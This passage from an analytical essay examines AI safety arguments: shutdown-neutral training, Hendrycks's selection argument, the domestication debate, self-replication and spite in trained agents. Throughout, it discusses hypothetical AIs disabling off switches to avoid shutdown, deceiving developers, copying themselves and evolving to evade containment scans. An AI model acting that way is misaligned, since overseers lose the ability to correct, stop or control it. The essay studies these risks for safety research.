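Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes an agent perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the 100, while a perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues know this, but they define usefulness relative to length because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer runs, the preference they want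 to remove. In deployment, the loss takes another form. The legal summariser loses 0.4 points, and a robot that followed the rule strictly would not spend a minute charging its battery if the only benefit was to run for longer.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need such an unusual remedy. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares what people want could likewise treat a request to stop as information about what they want. Suppose the coffee robot believes that people reach for the switch only when something is wrong with the coffee, so that delivering it would be worth −1. Disabling the switch then yields 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.55, against 0.8 for leaving it alone, so the robot has no incentive to disable it, even though its preferences about length haven't been changed. Russell and others have worked on designs of this kind for years.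 These designs need an agent that cares about the right things and trusts people's reasons for stopping it. Thornley's proposal is for the case where developers have failed to produce such an agent, so its appeal depends on how likely one thinks that failure is.

DReST comes closer to designing a trait out than a rule against touching the switch would, because it changes the reward that makes longer runs attractive. It doesn't deal with whatever a model has copied from stories about machines that refuse to be shut down. Later training may also be a problem. In the table, ordinary reward lowered neutrality in all four models, most clearly in Qwen3-14B, from 0.23 to 0.03, so a company that used DReST once and then went back to ordinary rewards might well undo its effect. The researchers suggest using DReST in the environments where companies would train their agents anyway.

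### How much the evolutionary argument establishes

Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence doesn't bring a love of power with it, and that a machine without our ancestry has no inherited reason to enjoy ruling or fear death. Human history alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting an AI takeover. But the coffee robot, which also lacks our ancestry, disables its off switch because there is a small chance it will be interrupted before it finishes its job. The evolutionary argument doesn't address that reason, or what models learn by imitating people who do love power. In current agents, tests mostly detect a reluctance to stop work. Nobody has shown that this would grow into anything like domination in more capable systems, but the lack of a survival instinct doesn't rule it out.

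## Selfishness under competition

Zador and LeCun expected AI to have no drive to dominate because it never went through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI is going through natural selection now, as companies and governments keep the systems that help them beat their rivals. The argument is about the whole population of AI systems. It doesn't depend on a machine inheriting anything from apes, or on a single agent working out why it should disable its off switch.

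### Hendrycks's argument

Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

1. Individuals differ from one another (variation).
2. Some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).
3. Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention).

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Their features differed, users moved to the browsers they liked, and developers built new versions on old code. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions. Companies offer many models, reuse the methods and data behind the successful ones, and drop those that nobody wants.

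The second step in Hendrycks's argument is that selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intention. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. In Hendrycks's AI example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it should earn at least as much. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. One careful developer can't solve the problem, because less careful developers will sell the more competitive product.

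Even a small advantage can make a trait common after many rounds of selection. Suppose that 1% of the agents in a market are unscrupulous, and that each round of purchases multiplies the ratio of unscrupulous to scrupulous agents by 1.02. Unscrupulous agents make up half the market after about 232 rounds, or about 48 if the multiplier is 1.1. Hendrycks expects the rounds to become very short, since software can change in minutes while a human generation takes decades.

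But being unscrupulous can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an unscrupulous agent earns 2% more than a scrupulous one, but costs its owner half of a round's earnings each time it is caught. If it is caught in more than 4% of rounds, it is the worse purchase, and it dies out by the same arithmetic. Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some trait will spread, but which one depends on who chooses the agents and how much they can see.

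Hendrycks anticipates the objection that people select AIs, as breeders select dogs. In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks answers that competition mostly dictates what people choose, so the difference between natural and artificial selection hardly matters. The evidence offered is the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the rules inside Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers then moved to deep learning, which performs much better but is far harder to inspect. This is a fair example of competition eroding a safety property. It is an example of selfishness only in the very broad sense that Hendrycks accepts, in which an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless counts as selfish even if it has no idea what a person is.

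### Domestication and blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that almost anything does. Dog breeding meets them even when the breeder refuses to mate any dog that growls, because dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit it, and the gentle dogs have more puppies. This produces meek dogs, roughly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI.

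In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich treat being "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. They borrow the idea of Darwinian spaces from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places each evolving population along several dimensions. These include how faithfully its members copy themselves, whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its success, and how far that success depends on the individual's own features instead of luck. Wild animals score high on most of these dimensions, but technology often doesn't. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, while those in nature are small and random. Companies also borrow ideas from their rivals, so an AI system has no clear line of descent.

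Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is whether anyone with foresight directs the selection. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, current AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

In blind selection, traits spread because they help their bearers survive and reproduce, without anyone choosing them. Self-preservation and grabbing resources help in nearly every environment. Under domestication, the traits that spread are the ones the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks conflates the two, because he applies a definition of natural selection that includes dog breeding to AI, then predicts traits that only blind selection reliably produces.

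The charge is fair, but less reassuring than it may seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some people breed dogs to fight and armies will want lethal AI. Their argument must also account for breeders who want a docile product but can't insist on it because of competition. They point to aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became much safer over the decades. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. However, a plane crash is impossible to miss and harms the airline's own customers. An AI that quietly misleads third parties on its owner's behalf is harder to notice, and its owner may have no reason to complain.

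Boudry and Friederich concede two differences of their own, that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor and that engineers don't understand its inner workings. They reply to the second that breeders knew nothing about genetics for most of history and still weren't selecting blindly, although their crops sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. The potato example is not very reassuring, because those breeders had complete control of reproduction and still got a toxic potato when they wanted a better one.

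Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that wants to survive and hides this from the people selecting it. They object that this story assumes the selfishness it should explain. That is a good objection to natural selection as the explanation, but the initial selfishness could have another source. For example, an AI might try to stay in operation because doing so helps it achieve other goals.

Boudry and Friederich fully agree with Hendrycks on one point. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, selection would become blind, and after many generations it could produce systems that resist being switched off or reprogrammed. Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, which would then no longer be blind but wouldn't be under human direction either.

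### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same division as Boudry and Friederich. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some programs evolved into parasites, although nobody had designed them to exploit others.

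The two sides disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues see a step towards one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring, which means the process is still breeding, though highly automated.

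Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding is safe. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, farmers bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect the farmers' ability to control them. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and people stay in control because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players after decades of selection and are no harder to control. The example is weak here too, because an agent selected for planning, writing code and persuading people is acquiring the skills it would need to evade control, while a chess program is not. But Boudry is right that a skill isn't a motive, so the argument from cognitive capacity needs a further premise about where the motive comes from.

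An AI model can also have many breeders. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if the original company selects for docility, a platform that later adapts the model may select for holding users' attention, and a criminal for getting past filters. Boudry replies that dogs, too, had thousands of independent breeders, whose different tastes made it less likely that all dogs would end up alike. The criminals are breeding for what they want, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. They are therefore to blame, but the resulting system is no less harmful, and a designer who hoped to keep the trait out has still failed.

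The biologists' best argument, which concerns containment, is that an imperfect attempt to wipe out an evolving population selects for whatever evades it. This is why heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Suppose that one in 10,000 copies of an escaped AI can hide from a scan, and that each scan deletes 99% of the copies that can't. Each scan then multiplies the ratio of copies that can hide to copies that can't by 100, from about 1:10,000 to 1:100, then 1:1, then 100:1. If the survivors multiply between scans and pass on the ability, about 99% of the population can hide after three scans. A scan that deleted half of the copies that can't hide would only double the ratio. Harsher measures therefore select more strongly for evasion, unless they succeed completely.

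Boudry accepts this and expects that some self-copying AI will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice, but disputes that it would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing disaster, and parasites seldom exterminate their hosts. Humans did drive several large animals to extinction, but Boudry treats this as an exception because those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas a feral AI would face well-behaved AIs defending us. This argument depends on the defending AIs staying both loyal and capable. One reader of the essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so an escaped AI might stay fairly docile for a while.

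Boudry condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying precautions when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that the same principle has held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, causing large losses of life and health, although a narrower version for true catastrophes may be defensible.

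They also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry argues that deception in the biological sense needs an interest, such as that of a gene whose future copies depend on fooling a predator. A language model in use has nothing like this at stake, on this view, and only appears to deceive because it imitates human text. Boudry adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's chances of surviving. However, retraining removes only the deception that developers notice. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. They are surely right about the person deceived, but Boudry's distinction still matters to a designer, because removing a copied trait takes different measures from removing one that selection keeps rewarding.

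Evidence about reproduction poses the most difficulty for Boudry. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which language models broke into vulnerable computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Blind selection would also require copies that vary, pass on their differences and survive for many generations. Still, Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean control of reproduction, and Boudry's reply to the biologists does not address these studies.

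The two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### How selection for one trait changes another

Much of this dispute is about side effects. Developers don't set out to breed uncontrollable AI, so the question is whether selecting for something else could produce it. Animal breeders have a standard way to calculate such effects, which starts from the breeder's equation:

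R = h² × S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the animals chosen as parents and its average in the whole population. R is the resulting change in the average in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on reliably.

Suppose that hens lay an average of 200 eggs a year, and a farmer breeds from hens that average 240. S, the difference between these averages, is 40. If the heritability is 0.25, the next generation should average 10 more eggs a year than the last.

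If some of the same genes also affect a second trait, that trait changes too. The correlated response is

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

where i is S divided by the standard deviation of the selected trait, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. Say the second trait is aggressive pecking, which averages 10 pecks an hour with a standard deviation of 5 and a heritability of 0.16, and that r is 0.5. Then

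CR = 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5.

Pecking rises by half a peck an hour in each generation, although the farmer never selected for it. If these values stayed the same for ten generations, the hens would lay 300 eggs a year and peck each other 50% more often. If r were −0.5, pecking would fall just as fast, and if r were zero, it wouldn't change.

In these terms, Müller and colleagues claim that cognitive capacity and controllability are negatively correlated in AI, while Boudry's chess programs suggest a correlation of about zero. Neither side offers an estimate. Research on farm animals suggests that the sign can't be guessed from general principles. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites evidence that selection for egg production made hens more dominant and aggressive, but that selection for juvenile body weight made poultry less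 aggressive.

Software differs from hens in one respect that makes side effects stronger. A hen passes on only part of what makes her unusual, whereas a developer can copy a model exactly. If both heritabilities in the example were 1, pecking would rise by 2.5 pecks per generation instead of 0.5. (Exact copying creates no new variation, though, so developers have to supply it with further training or new designs.)

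### Muir's hens

Hens injure and kill one another, and many farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, more than 20 years of selection in a commercial line called Dekalb XL greatly increased egg production, but deaths from aggression, feather pecking and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

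Breeding from the survivors to reduce cannibalism in hens can backfire, because a hen may have survived by killing her cage-mates. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* puts the heritability of mortality at only 3% to 10%, and explains that the usual methods ignore a bird's effect on its cage-mates.

Breeders deal with this by separating a hen's direct effect on her own performance from her associative effect on the performance of others. Suppose that a bully in a nine-hen cage lays 20 more eggs than average, but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer. The cage then produces 20 fewer eggs in total. A farmer who scores hens individually would breed from her, but one who scores whole cages would not.

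The geneticist William Muir scored whole cages. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each father together, and either kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the group size as nine. The results for birds in shared cages were:

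| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Longer survival alone would have raised the egg figure to about 180, and the rest of the increase came from a higher rate of laying.

Muir also kept an unselected line, but in single cages, where the birds couldn't attack each other. Its mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%, so the selected birds died in shared cages at about the same rate as unselected birds did alone. Because the unselected birds were kept alone, we can't tell from them how much mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for example because of better management. But better management is unlikely to explain most of a fall from 68% to under 9%.

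Beak trimming blunts the beak but leaves the hen's tendency to peck. Muir's method changed the tendency itself by changing the criterion for selecting hens, and Muir suggested that it might make trimming unnecessary. Nobody had to measure aggression or find its genetic basis, and the hens laid more eggs. This is about as close as any example in this debate comes to designing a trait out.

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, seldom exchange members, and leave no survivors when they fail. AI agents could meet these conditions more easily than animals do, because a developer can fill a team with copies of one model and delete them all if the team fails. Scoring the team as a whole would then be a way to follow Althaus and Baumann's advice to make cooperation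 advantageous.

But a team of AI agents can cooperate well at everyone else's expense. Hendrycks counts AIs that are altruistic only towards other AIs as selfish, because an agent that helps others like itself helps spread the information they share. A developer who copied Muir would have to include effects on users and bystanders in the group's score. Harm to a bystander whom the developer never meets is harder to count than eggs.

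### The Russian foxes

Muir changed a social trait indirectly, whereas the breeders in the best-known domestication experiment selected for the trait they wanted. The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began that experiment in 1959. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the founders were 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, the researchers bred only from the foxes that reacted to a person in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails. These were roughly 5% of the males and 20% of the females.

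Most of the original foxes had been fearful, aggressive or both. *Human Social Evolution* recounts that within several generations the population was seeking out human contact. Floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts also appeared, although nobody had selected for them, and the foxes' hormonal stress system became less active. Many people took this to show that selecting for tameness also produces a whole "domestication syndrome", which would be a very large correlated response.

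Later researchers questioned that reading. People had been breeding the founders' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, so the founders were not wild animals. *Fear and Foxes* describes how researchers used mitochondrial DNA to trace the farm foxes to Canada, where breeders on Prince Edward Island had wanted foxes with good fur that would reproduce in captivity. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises the criticism by Lord and colleagues, who argued that the founders already had some of the supposed new features. They added that the breeders had started with a few unusually friendly animals, so chance could have made a rare feature common. Defenders of the experiment replied that finding the syndrome in the founders can't show that the syndrome doesn't exist.

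The dispute is mostly about the ears and tails. The foxes' behaviour did change, but they started out less wild than the original account implied, so the change was smaller. The experiment still supports Boudry and Friederich by showing that breeders who select hard for docility can get it quickly. It also weakens the claim that people have bred animals only for traits that don't affect control. But the result may not carry over to AI, because Belyaev started with animals that had already adjusted to cages and people, while a developer starts with a model that has learned from what people write, including their lies and threats.

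### What breeders had

Belyaev's team could watch how a fox reacted to a hand, and Muir could count dead hens. Developers can watch behaviour too, but Müller and colleagues stress that testing a complex system from the outside can miss rare disasters. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. At a million tasks a day, the same model would fail about 100 times a day. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals from the outside, without knowing what was happening in their genes. That is true, but a dog with a hidden defect is only one animal, while every copy of a model has the same defect. Some models may also work out that they are being tested, which a fox doesn't know.

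Breeders also controlled whether their caged hens had chicks. A company that keeps its model's weights private has similar control as long as nobody steals them and the model can't copy itself, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) think that regulators need a way to tell when a system is approaching the point where it could evolve by itself. They propose checking whether it can create new instances, whether changes to its memory or tools persist, what makes its versions differ, what selects among them, and what it can reach outside its own environment. Under their proposal, developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees, and no agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised.

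Finally, foxes have only one litter a year, so Belyaev's successors had time to examine each generation carefully before choosing the parents of the next. They did this for decades. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model: ordinary natural selection, evolution in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, and evolution in which the agents themselves create and choose new variants. When learning works well enough, each kind adapts faster than the one before. Faster adaptation promotes whatever the selection criterion rewards, so if the criterion is mistaken, the population reaches the bad behaviour sooner and nothing in the process corrects the mistake. A developer could slow down until testing caught up, but would then fall behind any competitor that didn't.

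## Spite and revenge

A spiteful agent is willing to lose something in order to harm others, whereas a selfish agent harms them when it gains by doing so. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as wanting to thwart other agents' wishes for the sake of it, at least under some conditions. This includes a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm, and hostility to a particular group. An agent that punishes cheats only to discourage cheating isn't vengeful in this sense, though an observer might not be able to tell.

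Macé and colleagues wrote the piece at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. One of their worries is that spite makes conflict between AI systems more likely. Suppose two AIs can split 10 units of a resource equally, or fight, which would leave the stronger with 4 and the weaker with 2. If the stronger one is merely selfish, it settles, because 5 units is more than 4. But if it dislikes each unit its rival holds half as much as it likes a unit of its own, settling is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and fighting is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so it fights, as it would with any fraction above a third.

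The other reason to focus on spite is that agents generally protect their own preferences, so a spiteful motive may last once an AI has it. Macé and colleagues intend their remedies mainly for cases where developers have failed to give an AI the goals they wanted. Even then, an AI that doesn't care about people would probably be less bad than one that wants to hurt them.

### Why people take revenge

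Nearly everyone sometimes wants to hurt someone who has done wrong, though few people want to hurt everybody. The usual explanation is deterrence, since people hesitate to rob someone who is known to retaliate. But once the robbery is over, retaliation takes effort and risk and may not bring the goods back, so a calculating victim would let the matter drop, and robbers would know that. A victim who wants revenge for its own sake will retaliate anyway. The desire for revenge therefore works as a commitment device, which makes a threat believable by removing the temptation to back down.

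If that is right, people can take revenge without thinking about deterrence, and often they seem to. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, which reports that people cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they give more weight to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than other people, which is odd if they take revenge for protection.

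This shows that a motive can outlive the circumstances that made it useful, but it doesn't refute deterrence as the evolutionary explanation. Macé and colleagues suggest that disproportionate revenge may be a case of deterrence generalising badly, though they allow that vengefulness may also have had other causes. Their most extreme example is the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment, which someone who knew only that retaliation deters robbers would be unlikely to predict.

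Hostility to other groups has a different explanation. One hypothesis is that it evolved when groups of men competed for mates, so that one group's gain was the other's loss. Another is that it evolved because harming distant relatives left more for close relatives.

### Harming a rival to get ahead

Spite can also spread because success is relative. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that in a finite population, a player whose strategy resists invasion acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors'. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

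The reason is easy to work out. Suppose that an agent in a population of n pays a cost c to inflict harm h on one rival. Its own payoff falls by c. The average payoff of the other n − 1 agents falls by h/(n − 1), because only one of them is hurt. The attacker gains ground on the average rival when

h/(n − 1) > c.

With c = 1 and h = 3, the rivals' average falls by 3 when n = 2 and by 1.5 when n = 3, so the attacker gains relative to its rivals. At n = 4 the average falls by 1, which equals the attacker's own loss. In any larger population, the attacker falls behind.

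A large population doesn't always protect against spite, because the protection depends on how many agents the selection process compares at once. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard model of selection, which compares each strategy with the state of the whole population, rules out spite. They replaced it with a model in which selection depends on local outcomes. If a developer trains a million agents but picks the better of each pair, each agent is, for this purpose, in a population of two.

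Whether an attack helps the attacker also depends on how the developer selects agents. If three agents have 10 points each and one gives up 1 point to make another lose 3, they end up with 9, 7 and 10. The attacker is ahead of its rivals' average of 8.5, but the bystander has the top score. A developer who keeps only the top scorer will keep the bystander, so under that rule an attack helps the attacker only if it lowers the score of an agent that would otherwise have won.

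Not everyone would call this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive the same inequality and argue that the behaviour is selfish, because the attacker or its offspring benefit from weaker competition. In biology, spite has to reduce the actor's own lifetime reproductive success. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a social behaviour when

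−C + RB > 0,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their genetic relatedness. Harm makes B negative, so a costly attack can spread only if R is negative too. Patel and colleagues measure R as (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂), where Q₁ is the actor's genetic similarity to the victims and Q₂ is its similarity to those who gain from the victims' loss. If Q₁ is 0.1 and Q₂ is 0.4, R is −0.5, and paying 1 to inflict a harm of 3 gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the attack spreads. If the actor picks victims at random, Q₁ equals Q₂, R is zero and the attack doesn't spread. Biological spite therefore requires telling kin from strangers, which fits the second explanation of hostility between groups.

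For someone designing an AI, the biologists' label matters less than the agent's motive. Training might reward harm because it brings an advantage and still produce an agent that wants to do harm for its own sake. Macé and colleagues also think hostility between groups could emerge if developers train agents in groups and select groups on relative performance. This complicates any attempt to copy Muir's experiment with hens. His cages competed for places in the next generation without any hen being able to reach into another cage, but teams of software agents may be able to sabotage one another.

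### Spite that pays by changing what others do

The commitment explanation has a mathematical version. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, start from a game in which each of two players chooses a level of activity, a, and player i receives

aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ).

If κ is negative, each player's activity hurts the other. With κ = −1 and m = 12, the players are like two firms selling into one market, where every extra unit lowers the price for both. Selection acts on a number α, the weight that a player gives to the other's payoff. A selfish player has α = 0 and a spiteful one has a negative α. Earlier work had shown that, if the players know each other's preferences, the stable value is α = κ/(2 − κ), which here is −1/3. The payoffs to the player named on the left are:

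| | Against a selfish rival | Against a spiteful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16 | 12.96 |
| Spiteful | 17.28 | 13.5 |

Two selfish firms produce 4 units each. When one of them becomes spiteful, it produces 4.8, and its rival, expecting this, cuts back to 3.6. The spiteful firm earns more than before. When both are spiteful, both earn less than two selfish firms would, yet neither gains by giving up its spite. This happens even though selection depends only on each firm's own payoff, not on how it compares with its rival's.

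The result depends on the rival reacting. When DiGiovanni and colleagues allowed players to commit to a fixed action regardless of the opponent, spite was no longer the only stable outcome. When they added even a tiny penalty for working out the best response, the winning strategy was to always take the action that selfish players would choose. But players that face many different games need a separate rule for each, and if the penalty for each rule is large enough, a single preference that covers every game incurs a smaller penalty overall. In simulations with such penalties, spite came back.

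The researchers also simulated how much it helps to remove harmful games, by mixing games in which activity strongly hurt the other player (κ = −0.75) with games in which it slightly helped (κ = 0.05). A small share of harmful games was enough to produce spite, and above about 10% the strength of the spite hardly changed, so cutting the share from half to 15% would have made almost no difference. An equal mix of harmful and helpful games of the same strength (κ = −0.5 and 0.5) produced altruism, so adding games that strongly reward mutual help may work better than removing most of the harmful ones. These were populations of ten simulated players whose concern for others was a single number, far simpler than a language model.

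### Four routes into a trained system

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce a spiteful AI, and they list changes to training that might prevent it. The two match up roughly as follows:

| Route | How spite arises | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Other agents give way to an agent that will accept large losses in a fight | Remove games that resemble Chicken |
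| Direct proxy for reward | Hurting competitors raises the agent's score or rank | Select on absolute performance, replace zero-sum games, reward helping others |
| Imitation | The agent learns from people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them | Instruct the people giving demonstrations, filter the data |
| Faulty generalisation | A useful habit, such as deterrence, spreads to cases where it makes no sense | Search for situations that provoke spite, and penalise it there |

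In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing the same, so a reputation for recklessness is valuable. The firms in the example above and the parties to many negotiations are in the same position. A company that wants an AI to negotiate may not want to give up that kind of practice. Macé and colleagues accept that someone has to show that the remedies don't make systems much less competitive.

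A reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* asked how spite could be intrinsic if it serves as a commitment device, which is a means to an end. Selection keeps the motive because it is useful, but the agent wants the harm for its own sake. This makes spite more worrying, because the agent has no reason to stop when the harm is no longer useful.

Neither remedy for the second route, removing zero-sum games or scoring agents by their absolute payoffs, is enough on its own. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, point out that scoring players by the difference between their payoffs turns every symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum game. Two agents that cooperate and earn 5 each both score zero, as they would if they had earned 1 each. A developer who removes every zero-sum game but still selects agents by relative score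 therefore reintroduces them. Absolute scoring isn't enough either, because hurting the opponent is the only way to do well in a real zero-sum game, and in the example of the two firms spite was rewarded even under absolute scoring.

Some zero-sum training may also be useful for safety. Macé and colleagues make an exception for Debate, a proposed method in which two AIs argue against each other so a person can judge who is right. And relative scoring does no harm when competitors can't affect one another. If a developer generates 100 answers separately and keeps the best, no answer can lower another's score, so h is zero.

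Rewarding agents for helping others seems like the most direct cure for spite, though in principle it could backfire. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) explains that players who care more about each other can end up with lower payoffs, but only at unstable equilibria, from which a small disturbance would move them away. At a stable equilibrium, more altruism raises the total payoff or leaves it unchanged.

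Imitation is harder to deal with because a model can learn spite from behavior that isn't spiteful. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that human negotiators often see a conflict as more zero-sum than it is. A model that copied their bargaining might learn to treat any gain for the other side as a loss, even if none of the negotiators was malicious. A filter that removed only cruel examples would leave this bargaining in the training data.

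Very little text may be enough to make a model antisocial. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave language models further training on questionnaire items about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. As few as 36 items produced antisocial behaviour that spread beyond the questionnaire. Because that training was concentrated and deliberate, 36 such items scattered through ordinary pretraining data would presumably do much less. Still, a filter can remove nearly all the spite from a dataset and leave far more than 36 examples behind.

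The fourth remedy is the closest to suppression, and it has the same weakness as training Claude models on scenarios that resembled the blackmail tests.

### Objections to the plan

Training can't correct a punishment that an agent never carries out. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each in every round in which they cooperate and 1 point each when both refuse. A "grim trigger" agent cooperates until the other lets it down, and then refuses forever. Against a reliable partner, it scores the same as an agent that would refuse once and forgive. But if, after release, the partner fails by accident in round 10 of 100, the grim agent's response can make each of them lose 2 points a round for 90 rounds, or 180 points. Macé and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and it is one of their reasons for wanting to search for conflict deliberately. An easy way to start would be to make agents fail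 at random during training, so that agents carry out every punishment and their scores reflect the points lost.

Another objection is that a less spiteful agent may be easier to exploit. If rivals know that an AI won't fight out of spite, they may offer it worse terms, which would be a loss if the AI was working for people. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know what determined the AI's preferences or may have fixed their own policy in advance. And if the AI has bad goals, there is less reason to want it to bargain well. They judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

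This reply is hard to reconcile with the first route. Spite works as a commitment device only if others notice it and give way. If rivals won't react to an AI becoming less spiteful, they presumably wouldn't have reacted much to its spite either, so selection would do little to favour spite as a commitment device. Both claims can be true if agents learn each other's preferences through repeated play in training but meet strangers after release. Otherwise, the more plausible the first route is, the more reason there is to worry that rivals would exploit a less spiteful AI.

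The Center on Long-Term Risk has since planned work on avoiding this dilemma through what it calls safe Pareto improvements, arrangements that make conflict less destructive without shifting bargaining power to either side. It warns that AIs or their human supervisors might make commitments that rule out such arrangements.

A designer also has to tell spite from legitimate punishment. Most people would want an AI that manages a shared resource to penalise someone who keeps stealing from it. Taylor (2024), in *Measurement Research Agenda*, separates punitiveness, a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately, from useful deterrence. Taylor attributes a preference to a system only if it chooses actions it believes will bring about the same result across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training, so one harsh response is weak evidence of punitiveness. Taylor also asks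 whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

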